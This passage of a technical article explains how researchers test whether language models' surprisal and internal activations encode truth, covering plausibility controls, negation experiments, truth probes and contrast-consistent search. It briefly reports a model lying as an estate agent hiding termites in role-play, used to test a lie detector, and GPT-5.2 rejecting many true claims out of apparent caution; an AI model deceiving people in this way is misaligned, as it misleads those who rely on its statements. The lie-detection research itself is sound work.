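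Association is little help with such a pair, since both terms belong to the topic. The wording did not reveal the answers either. Several text classifiers scored between 38% and 51% on a sample of 88 statements, though a test that small could have missed a moderate difference.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for verdicts and did not measure surprisal. They presented the claims one at a time, in lists of ten, or as a pair from which the model had to choose the more accurate claim:

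| Presentation | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 72.1% | 52.0% | 92.3% |
| Lists of ten | 74.7% | 68.5% | 80.9% |
| Pairs, true claim first | 80.9% | – | – |
| Pairs, false claim first | 78.3% | – | – |

When shown the claims one at a time, GPT-5.2 rejected 48% of the true ones. Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute this more to caution than to missing knowledge. The model may instead have rejected many true claims about syntax because they seem implausible. The study has no plausibility ratings, so it can't separate these explanations.

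Showing the claims in pairs raised accuracy, partly because the task is easier. If the model had kept its verdicts on the single claims and guessed whenever both claims in a pair had the same verdict, it would have chosen correctly in (52.0 + 92.3)/2 = 72.2% of pairs. The actual results were six to nine points higher. A tendency to answer "false" affects both claims equally, so it matters less in a comparison, and the model can also use differences too small to change a verdict. Pair results therefore overstate how well the model would judge a claim on its own.

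The order of the claims in a pair also affects the model's choice. When both claims were true, GPT-5.2 chose the second one 61% of the time. Researchers should present every pair in both orders and average the results. Measuring the surprisal of each statement separately avoids this problem.

The study also shows that plausible falsehoods are more open to dispute than obvious ones like the flying zebra. The dataset labels "In Samoan, some intransitive verbs combine with an ergative subject" as false, but GPT-5.2 accepted it, citing optional uses of the ergative. Catalán Gris and Gerdes count this as an error but acknowledge that truth in linguistics depends partly on the theory one adopts.

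### A two-by-two design

A good test needs surprising truths as well as plausible falsehoods. Surprising truths are true statements that general associations make seem unlikely. If every true statement in the test is plausible, a model that relies on plausibility alone will classify all of them correctly.

Reno, Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles, because the coast of California slants to the south-east. "Reno is west of Los Angeles" is therefore a surprising truth, and "Los Angeles is west of Reno" is a plausible falsehood. Denver provides the ordinary case, where the true statement is also the plausible one. The surprisals below are invented, in nats:

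| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | Los Angeles is west of Denver: 20 | Reno is west of Los Angeles: 25 |
| False | Los Angeles is west of Reno: 22 | Denver is west of Los Angeles: 29 |

The Denver pair has a gap of 29 − 20 = 9 nats, and the Reno pair has a gap of 22 − 25 = −3. In the Denver pair, truth and plausibility work together. In the Reno pair, they work against each other. If each has the same strength in both pairs, then

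truth + plausibility = 9

truth − plausibility = −3

Adding the equations gives a truth effect of 3 nats, and subtracting them gives a plausibility effect of 6 nats. A researcher with only the Denver pair would attribute all 9 nats to truth. The two statements in each pair contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain either effect.

A model that had stored neither fact and relied only on plausibility might have gaps of +6 and −6. Its truth effect would be zero, and it would get one pair right and the other wrong, as the model that used only word frequency did when the capitals were exchanged.

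Popular misconceptions are a natural source of plausible falsehoods, although those in TruthfulQA differ from the true answers in wording. Surprising truths are harder to find, because the model must have stored the fact while its general associations still favor the opposite claim. Trivia is a risky source because people like to repeat it. A model may have seen the sentence "Reno is west of Los Angeles" many times, which could lower the sentence's surprisal. Less famous facts of the same kind would be better. A researcher could use coordinates to find other such pairs of cities, then check that the model answers correctly about them.

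### Regression with plausibility ratings

The calculation above assumed that plausibility has the same strength in both pairs. In fact, Denver being west of Los Angeles may be much harder to accept than Reno being west of Los Angeles. The solution is to have someone rate every statement and include the ratings in a regression, which extends the earlier equation for length:

gap = a + bL + cF + dP + error

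Each variable describes a difference between the two statements in a pair:

- L is the number of extra tokens in the false statement.
- F is how much rarer the false statement's critical word is, measured as a difference in log frequency.
- P is the true statement's plausibility rating minus the false statement's.

The intercept, a, is the truth effect, meaning the expected gap between a true and a false statement that are equally long, common and plausible.

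In the city pairs, L and F are zero because the words are the same. Suppose people rate plausibility from 1 to 7, and the true statement scores 5 points higher in the Denver pair and 3 points lower in the Reno pair. From the Reno pair to the Denver pair, P rises by 8 points, from −3 to 5, and the gap rises by 12 nats, from −3 to 9. This gives d = 12/8 = 1.5 nats per point and a = 9 − 1.5 × 5 = 1.5 nats. The truth effect is half the size given by the simple calculation, because the Denver pair differs more in plausibility than the Reno pair. A real study would need many pairs, since two points can't show how well the line fits.

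P must be zero when the two statements are equally plausible. Statistical programs often subtract a variable's average from its values, which here would turn the intercept into the average gap, the figure the regression was supposed to correct.

Michaelov and colleagues ran a similar regression, but predicted whether the model chose correctly rather than the size of the gap. They included human plausibility ratings, word frequency and a measure of how related each ending was to the rest of the sentence, and each had a significant effect after controlling for the others. Relatedness would therefore be a sensible addition to the equation above.

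Errors in the ratings can create a truth effect where none exists. Suppose a model has no truth effect, each point of plausibility changes surprise by 2 nats, and true statements are 3 points more plausible on average. Plausibility alone then produces an average gap of 6 nats. If 30% of the variance in P is random error, the regression will estimate d at about 1.4 instead of 2, and the intercept will be 6 − 1.4 × 3 = 1.8 nats.

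Using more raters reduces this problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* collected at least 18 ratings for each sentence in its main dataset. Balancing the dataset helps more. If the dataset includes enough surprising truths for P to average zero, the intercept equals the average gap of the pairs, and errors in d no longer affect it.

### Who should rate plausibility

The main objection to having the tested model rate plausibility is that controlling for its ratings could remove the signal the researcher wants to measure. A model that has stored Canberra as the capital of Australia may rate "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as implausible for that reason. Its ratings would then include part of the truth effect, and controlling for them would subtract that part.

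When the rating is the model's own surprisal, the regression cannot detect stored knowledge at all. P and the gap would be the same number, so the best fit would always be d = 1 and a = 0, whatever the model had stored. Matching true and false statements on surprisal also hides stored knowledge. Suppose a stored fact adds 5 nats to the surprisal of a false statement. The false statement can match the true one only if other associations offset those 5 nats, so the researcher would be selecting falsehoods for which this happens.

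The datasets of Servedio and colleagues are therefore unsuitable for testing whether the same models find falsehoods more surprising, because selecting true and false statements with nearly equal perplexity determined the result in advance. Servedio and colleagues used the datasets to test probes, and the objection is much weaker for that purpose, since keeping perplexity nearly equal is a reasonable way to find out whether activations contain anything that perplexity misses.

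Even a probe that correctly reads the information stored in a model can be marked wrong. If a model gives "Valletta is a city in Italy" a lower perplexity than the true statement, it may have stored the wrong country. A probe that labels the sentence as true would then match what the model stored but be counted as wrong. Servedio and colleagues themselves question whether perplexity is a good measure of plausibility, since other research found that models often give similar perplexities to sentences they have seen in training and sentences they haven't.

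Ratings from people avoid the circularity, because nothing the model has stored can affect them. But what the raters know can distort the average. Suppose six of ten raters know that the capital of Australia is Canberra and give "Sydney" a plausibility of 1, while the other four give it 6. The average is 3, which makes a very plausible falsehood look fairly implausible. Studies of invented events don't have this problem, because there is no fact about a nanny and a boy for the raters to know. In a test of truth, the researcher should ask the raters for the answer afterwards and use only the ratings of those who didn't know it.

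A second weakness is that people and models can have different associations. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, the correlation between model scores and human ratings averaged 0.59 for pairs with an impossible event but 0.17 for pairs with an unlikely one. Some of the mismatch comes from word frequency, which affects the models' scores more than people's ratings. Still, any association that a model has but people lack would remain in the intercept and look like an effect of truth.

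A weaker model is the other candidate. It learns from the same kind of text as the tested model, so its associations should be closer to that model's than a person's are, and it can rate thousands of statements cheaply. But it is hard to find one that has the associations without the facts. If the weaker model has stored some of the facts, its ratings will remove part of the truth effect. If it is so weak that it also lacks many of the associations, the effect of those associations will remain in the intercept. The researcher can check for stored facts by asking the weaker model the questions, but missing associations are harder to detect.

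Human ratings are probably better for a small set of important items, and a weaker model's ratings for a large set. Including both in the regression would also be reasonable, since they miss different things. For recent facts, an even better option is an earlier model of similar size whose training text ended before the fact existed. Its associations should be close to the tested model's, but it can't have stored, for example, who won an election that hadn't yet taken place.

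## Negated statements, where probability and truth part

Surprising truths like the position of Reno are hard to find, but adding "not" to ordinary statements produces any number of them. "Beijing is not in Japan" is true but odd to say, and "Beijing is not in China" is false although its words belong together:

| | Words that belong together | Words that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Beijing is in China (true) | Beijing is in Japan (false) |
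| Negated | Beijing is not in China (false) | Beijing is not in Japan (true) |

The true affirmative statement names the country more closely associated with the subject, while the true negated statement names the other country. Adding "not" would therefore reverse which of "China" and "Japan" has the higher surprisal if surprisal followed truth, but not if it followed association. Each country appears in one true and one false statement, so the frequency and length of its name can't explain a reversal.

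The design can also be written as a formula. Let match be +1 if the two names belong together and −1 if they don't, and let polarity be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

truth = match × polarity

where +1 means true and −1 means false. On affirmative statements truth and match are identical, so no experiment that uses only those can separate them.

### Brain responses to "A sparrow is not a vehicle"

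Psychologists used this design on people long before language models existed. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues showed volunteers sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and recorded the voltage on their scalps. The volunteers pressed a button to say whether each sentence was true or false.

Earlier work had found that a word that doesn't fit its sentence, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks", makes the voltage more negative, peaking after about 400 milliseconds. Researchers call this response the N400. Fischler and colleagues found a similar response to the last word of false affirmative sentences and true negated ones. "Vehicle" produced it in both "A sparrow is a vehicle" and "A sparrow is not a vehicle", so the response depended on the mismatch between the words rather than the truth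 of the sentence.

Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first process the statement being negated, "A sparrow is a vehicle", and then the negation. This fits earlier experiments, in which people took longer to accept a true negated sentence than to reject a false one. According to *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, the same pattern appears even when participants don't have to judge whether the sentences are true.

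People can judge whether a sparrow is a vehicle, so a measurement of a system can follow word association even when the system also has information about truth. Similarly, a language model's surprisal could follow association while its activations contain information about truth.

### From BERT to current models

Ettinger brought the test to language models in *What BERT is not* (2019), a set of diagnostics taken from psycholinguistic experiments. BERT, a Google model from 2018, predicts hidden words in a text. According to *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), Ettinger hid the category word in sentences like "A robin is a bird" and added "not" to a second version of each. BERT predicted the category word in both versions. Ettinger cautioned that the test sets were small.

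Newer models still make this error, as in the "kitchen" example from Shi and colleagues. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts built from 162 questions. For a negated prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "mammal" is right and "frog" is wrong. Without "not", "frog" is right. They compared the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two surprisals in nats, so this comparison gives a pair accuracy on the critical word.

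They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" shifts the balance towards the answer that is right for the negated prompt, by any amount. The last column gives accuracy on negated prompts after they disabled attention in the later layers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
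| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The high sensitivity overstates how well the model handles negation, because a pair can count as sensitive even when the model has the wrong order in the negated prompt. For example, "frog" might be 5 nats less surprising than "mammal" in the affirmative prompt and 3 nats less surprising in the negated one. This could happen if "not" simply made the next word harder to predict, which would shrink all such differences.

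However, 50% accuracy on the negated prompts is better than it seems. Llama gave "frog" and its equivalents the higher score in 95.2% of affirmative prompts. If "not" had no effect, or only shrank the differences between scores, the order would stay the same and Llama would get only 4.8% of the negated prompts right. It got 50.5% right, so "not" reversed the order in at least 45% of the pairs.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to attention heads in the later layers that promote words associated with the negated concept. When they restricted these layers so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the starting layer that worked best for each model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they also found that middle layers build a representation of the negated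 phrase, promoting "solid" for "not gas", for example. Information about negation is therefore often present in the model, but later layers partly override it before the model produces its probabilities.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports that commercial models can make similar errors. The study uses questions instead of statements and examines the generated answers, so it doesn't need surprisal. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a negation, and checked whether the answer changed. A model may still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?"

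GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 61% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Across six open models, repetition was more common when the model had given the original answer a higher probability. This complicates efforts to read truth from outputs, because a model should detect falsehood best on the facts it has stored most firmly.

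### Probability on negated statements

For complete statements, the clearest figures come from Marks and Tegmark. They took statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, added "not" to each, and calculated the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. For cities, the correlation was .85 for affirmative statements and −.63 for negated ones. For Spanish words, it was .95 and −.89. So true negated statements tend to be more surprising than false ones.

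A correlation r can be converted into an approximate AUC. If a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and each group's log-probabilities follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

and the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For r = −.63, d is −1.62 and the AUC is 0.13. These are the results for all four datasets when surprisal serves as a detector of false statements:

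| Dataset | Correlation | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | .85 | 0.99 |
| Cities, negated | −.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish words, affirmative | .95 | above 0.99 |
| Spanish words, negated | −.89 | below 0.01 |

A detector that seems almost perfect on affirmative statements is therefore almost always wrong on the negated Spanish ones. Someone who knew which statements contained "not" could reverse their scores, but the detector would then depend on a grammar rule added from outside.

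The reversal for cities is about half as strong as the original effect (d = −1.62, compared with 3.23). Adding "not" seems to have affected the probabilities, perhaps only by making the country harder to predict.

### Probes trained on affirmative statements

A probe can make the same mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes of Azaria and Mitchell for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained them on affirmative statements about several subjects and tested them on a subject left out of training. They then tested the same probes on negations of statements about that subject, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For each layer and dataset, they kept the best of ten probes:

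| | Layer 60 (last) | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after wider training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, after wider training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results without wider training were worse than guessing. The wider training added affirmative statements on the tested subject and negated statements on the other subject. For the probes tested on negated facts, for example, training included the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy was still only 53% to 60%.

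Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Association is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The probes got about 82% of the affirmative facts right, so if they had ignored "not", they would have got about 18% of the negated ones right. They actually got around 40%, so they had picked up something besides association. The choice of layers may also have lowered their accuracy, because other studies find that truth probes work best in the middle layers.

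Marks and Tegmark found a change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B that fits this explanation. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction from false to true negations of those statements. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association", and that a more abstract feature, possibly truth, becomes prominent later.

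### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that both features are present at once. They model a statement's activations as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is truth and p is polarity, both coded as +1 or −1. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

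Truth is match times polarity, so the product of truth and polarity, τ·p, is the match between the words. On simple statements like these, a polarity-sensitive truth direction therefore can't be distinguished from a direction for association. It orders the statements the same way as the N400 in Fischler's experiment and the log-probabilities of LLaMA-2-70B.

The formula explains why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails. As an invented example, let t_G be (2, 0) and t_P be (0, 3), with an average of zero. A probe that uses the difference between true and false affirmative statements multiplies the two activations by 2 and 3. A probe that uses only t_G multiplies them by 2 and 0:

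| Statement | Activations | Affirmative-only probe | Probe using t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China (true) | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Beijing is in Japan (false) | (−2, −3) | −13 | −4 |
| Beijing is not in Japan (true) | (2, −3) | −5 | 4 |
| Beijing is not in China (false) | (−2, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The affirmative-only probe gets both negated statements wrong. Its score for a true negated statement is

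(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

which is 4 − 9 = −5 here. Such a probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, fails systematically if t_P is longer, and is at chance if they are equal.

Bürger and colleagues tested the model on six topics, including cities, animals and inventors, with a negated version of every statement. They estimated the two directions by least squares from activations in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, holding out one topic at a time for testing. The AUC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while the AUC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA 2 families.

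This is good evidence that the model does more than associate words. A weighted sum of match and polarity can't correctly classify all four Beijing statements, because a match makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false. If a single direction ranks both kinds correctly, the model must already have combined the match with the negation by that layer.

Bürger and colleagues built a detector, called TTPD, from the two directions and another that separates affirmative from negated statements, because the two kinds of statement need slightly different thresholds. TTPD classified 93.9% of statements on new topics correctly. Ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6% when trained on both affirmative and negated statements, so including negated statements in the training data probably matters more than using TTPD.

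TTPD was 94% accurate at detecting lies in role-play, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B played an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers sorted 208 responses by hand, and the test used the 49 that were clearly lies and the 55 that were clearly truthful. The scenarios with an incentive to lie had different prompts from those without, so this isn't a matched comparison.

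There may be truth directions other than t_G and t_P. Bürger and colleagues say their analysis shows only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. After they removed those two directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it didn't transfer to other topics.

### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated Levinstein and Herrmann's test on eight Llama models. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of the six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using the layer where true and false statements were farthest apart. The probes generalised on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

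Bao and colleagues argue from these results that the earlier failure came from the language model and not from the probes. In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Their explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Bürger's formula if t_G becomes longer relative to t_P as models improve. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low standard. A probe can meet it when t_G is only slightly longer than t_P and still make many errors on negated statements.

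They also tested statements joined by "and" or "or", using probes trained on single statements, both affirmative and negated. For Llama-3.1-8B, every probe passed the same low standard. On three of the topics, the probes did notably better with "and" than with "or". Bürger and colleagues had likewise found that adding negated statements to the training data improved results on joined statements. Adding joined statements as well helped only a little more.

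### Negated statements that nobody would write

The main objection to these tests is that people rarely write sentences like "Beijing is not in Japan". They use negation to deny something a reader might believe. High surprisal on a true negated statement may therefore reflect how pointless the statement is, even if the model processes "not" correctly.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, raised this objection to Fischler's experiment. They compared negated sentences that are natural to say with others that are trivial. The true sentences of both kinds got similar ratings for truth but very different average scores for naturalness, on a scale from 1 to 5:

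- Natural negations, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", averaged 3.90.
- Trivial negations, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", averaged 1.93.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg measured the N400 in 24 people who read such sentences without judging them. When the negation was natural, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, just as in affirmative sentences. When the negation was trivial, true and false words produced about the same N400. Negation therefore doesn't always delay the effect of truth, but they don't rule out that readers process it in two steps under some conditions. Their critical words, such as "safe" and "dangerous", differed less in association than "bird" and "tree" do after "robin", which may explain why they found no reversal.

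Because of this objection, high surprisal is weaker evidence that a language model fails to process negation. A fairer test would use negations that someone has a reason to write, such as "The capital of Australia is not Sydney", paired with the false statement "The capital of Australia is not Canberra". But if "Sydney" were less surprising than "Canberra", the reason might be that people often correct this mistake in writing. Surprisal would still follow what people tend to write, so the objection doesn't make it a better detector of falsehood.

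Stating the mistaken belief first, as in "Many people think that the capital is Sydney", would make the negation natural, but mentioning "Sydney" there could by itself lower the word's surprisal in the negated statement.

The objection applies strongly to the questions used by Yoon and colleagues. Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", and someone who saw it might assume that "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". The researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unnatural. Pragmatics is a weaker explanation for the results of Zhou and colleagues. The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is also unusual, but "frog" is no more sensible there than "mammal", and disabling late attention would probably not have helped if the models were merely responding to odd wording.

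The objection applies less to probes. Bürger and colleagues' negated statements are as unnatural as the Beijing ones, and a probe that detected oddness would rank the false negated statements above the true ones. But true statements ranked above false ones along t_G, whether they were affirmative or negated.

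## Reading truth from internal activations

The direction that Bürger and colleagues found, which ranks true statements above false ones whatever their polarity, came from a procedure that nearly every study of truth in activations follows:

1. Give the model each statement and record its activations at one layer, over one token.
2. Set some topics aside for testing.
3. Fit a probe to the activations and true/false labels of the remaining topics.
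4. Score the statements on the held-out topics and compare the scores with their labels.

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the probe learns from the labels. The probe may succeed because the activations carry information about truth, or because it learned something from the labels that happens to work on the test statements.

### Choosing the token and layer

When Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the last word instead of at the full stop, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

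They chose the layer with a technique called patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements as examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. They ran the Chicago version again, copying in the Toronto activations for one token and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

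Copying had a strong effect for three groups of activations: those at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt. The first group probably represents the city, and the last probably represents the answer the model is about to output. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the group at the end of the statement represents its truth, and they used layer 15, the last layer in that group. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop played this role for cities but not for Spanish words, so a token that works for one subject may not work for another.

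Researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test results, because the best of several layers will look good partly by luck.

### Keeping related statements together

Splitting the statements randomly into training and test sets can give badly misleading results. Suppose each city appears in one true and one false statement, and the activations identify the city but contain no information about truth. If 80% of the statements are used for training, a test statement's partner is in the training set about 80% of the time. A probe that learns to label Baghdad "true" from the true statement will get the false one wrong. On the other 20% of test statements, the probe is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is about 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

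If each city instead had two wordings of the same statement, both with the same label, the same probe would score about 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Neither figure depends on what the model has stored. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split fixes the problem in both cases.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that used only the wording of the city statements scored 35% on their negations, well below chance. The negated set repeats every combination of city and country with the label reversed, so the classifier mislabelled the combinations it had memorised.

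The same reasoning applies to all the statements about one entity. If the training set labels "Hydrogen is a gas" as true, a probe can learn that fact from the label and apply it to "Hydrogen is a nonmetal gas" in the test set, even if the model never stored it. Holding out every statement about hydrogen prevents this. Holding out the whole topic of chemical elements is stricter, because the probe then can't use the topic's vocabulary or sentence templates either.

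### A trained classifier

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the activations to a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of multipliers, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the true statements get probabilities near 1 and the false ones near 0.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network instead. It passes the activations through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units before the final σ:

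h₁ = r(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = r(W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = r(W₃h₂ + b₃), p(true) = σ(w · h₃ + b)

The function r replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network learn patterns that a single weighted sum can't express.

Their dataset has 6,084 statements on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. Servedio and colleagues later rebuilt the dataset with more plausible falsehoods.

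At the best layer, the network's average accuracy on held-out topics was 83% for Llama-2-7B and 71% for OPT-6.7B. The same network scored only 54% on activations from BERT. OPT also scored 54% when it was given labelled examples and asked directly. Another baseline, much like the later method of Srey and colleagues, compared the statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" and scored 56%.

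A network of this size has about 1.1 million adjustable numbers, so it could memorise many of the roughly 5,000 training statements. Azaria and Mitchell tested this by shuffling the labels. The network reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data with the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% with the real ones. Because it can memorise to some extent, it should be judged by its accuracy on held-out topics.

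They also tried the probe on 245 factual statements that OPT had generated, 48.6% of which human judges labelled true. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was at most 64%, although the AUC reached 0.76. The probe gave most statements high scores. When they used 30% of the statements to choose a higher cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Layer 28 worked best for these statements, whereas layer 20 had worked best for the original dataset.

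In a list of hand-picked examples, OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a surprisal of 14.5 nats and "The world is round and rotates" 24.2 nats, so the false statement was far more probable as text. The probe scored the false statement 0.03 and the true one 0.62. Misspelling "Durant" in "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" added 26 nats of surprisal, but the probe still classified the statement as true. It failed on "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", perhaps because the word is so rare. These examples illustrate how surprisal can depend on wording that barely affects the probe, but they can't establish how often this happens.

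### The difference between class means

The probe that Marks and Tegmark proposed needs no training by trial and error. It averages the activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and those of the false statements, μ⁻, and uses the difference as its multipliers:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true) = σ(θ · x)

They first subtract the dataset's overall average from x, so that a score of zero falls between the two classes.

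This probe can be worse than logistic regression at classifying statements but better at finding the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activations for a true statement and subtracts it for a false one. A second feature, unrelated to truth, adds or subtracts (2, 2):

| Statement | Activations | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
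| True, second feature present | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, second feature absent | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, second feature present | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, second feature absent | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference between the means is (2, 0). Classifying with it gets two of the four statements wrong because the second feature interferes. Logistic regression would use multipliers proportional to (1, −1), which cancel this interference and classify all four correctly. But adding (2, 0) to a false statement turns it into the matching true one, so (1, 2) becomes (3, 2). Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which corresponds to none of the statements.

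When testing on the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark correct for such interference with p(true) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ describes how the activations vary together within each class. They use the uncorrected version on other datasets because the interfering features may differ there.

### Contrast-consistent search

Both of these probes need someone to label the statements as true or false, which is impossible if nobody knows the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs of texts but no labels. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "No" to make another, x⁻. One of the two answers must be right, but CCS isn't given a label showing which.

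The program records the activations for both texts. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a probe of the same form as logistic regression by minimising the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is lower when one of the probabilities is small.

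With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer the question, the program averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first case, this gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05 but reverses the answer, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure, which requires labels.

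"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and general questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their favouring one answer. Logistic regression trained on labelled activations averaged 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information in the activations.

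A further test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This substantially misled only one model, UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed about the same, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The main objection is that other features can minimize the loss as well as truth does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the loss zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

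The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether CCS finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing movie reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

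A second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more realistic addition to the prompts, the opinion of a character called Alice on each review. CCS learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another task, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the probes still learned her answers for one category of text. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. Subtracting the averages doesn't solve this, because it removes one prominent feature and the next most prominent may not be knowledge either, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes.

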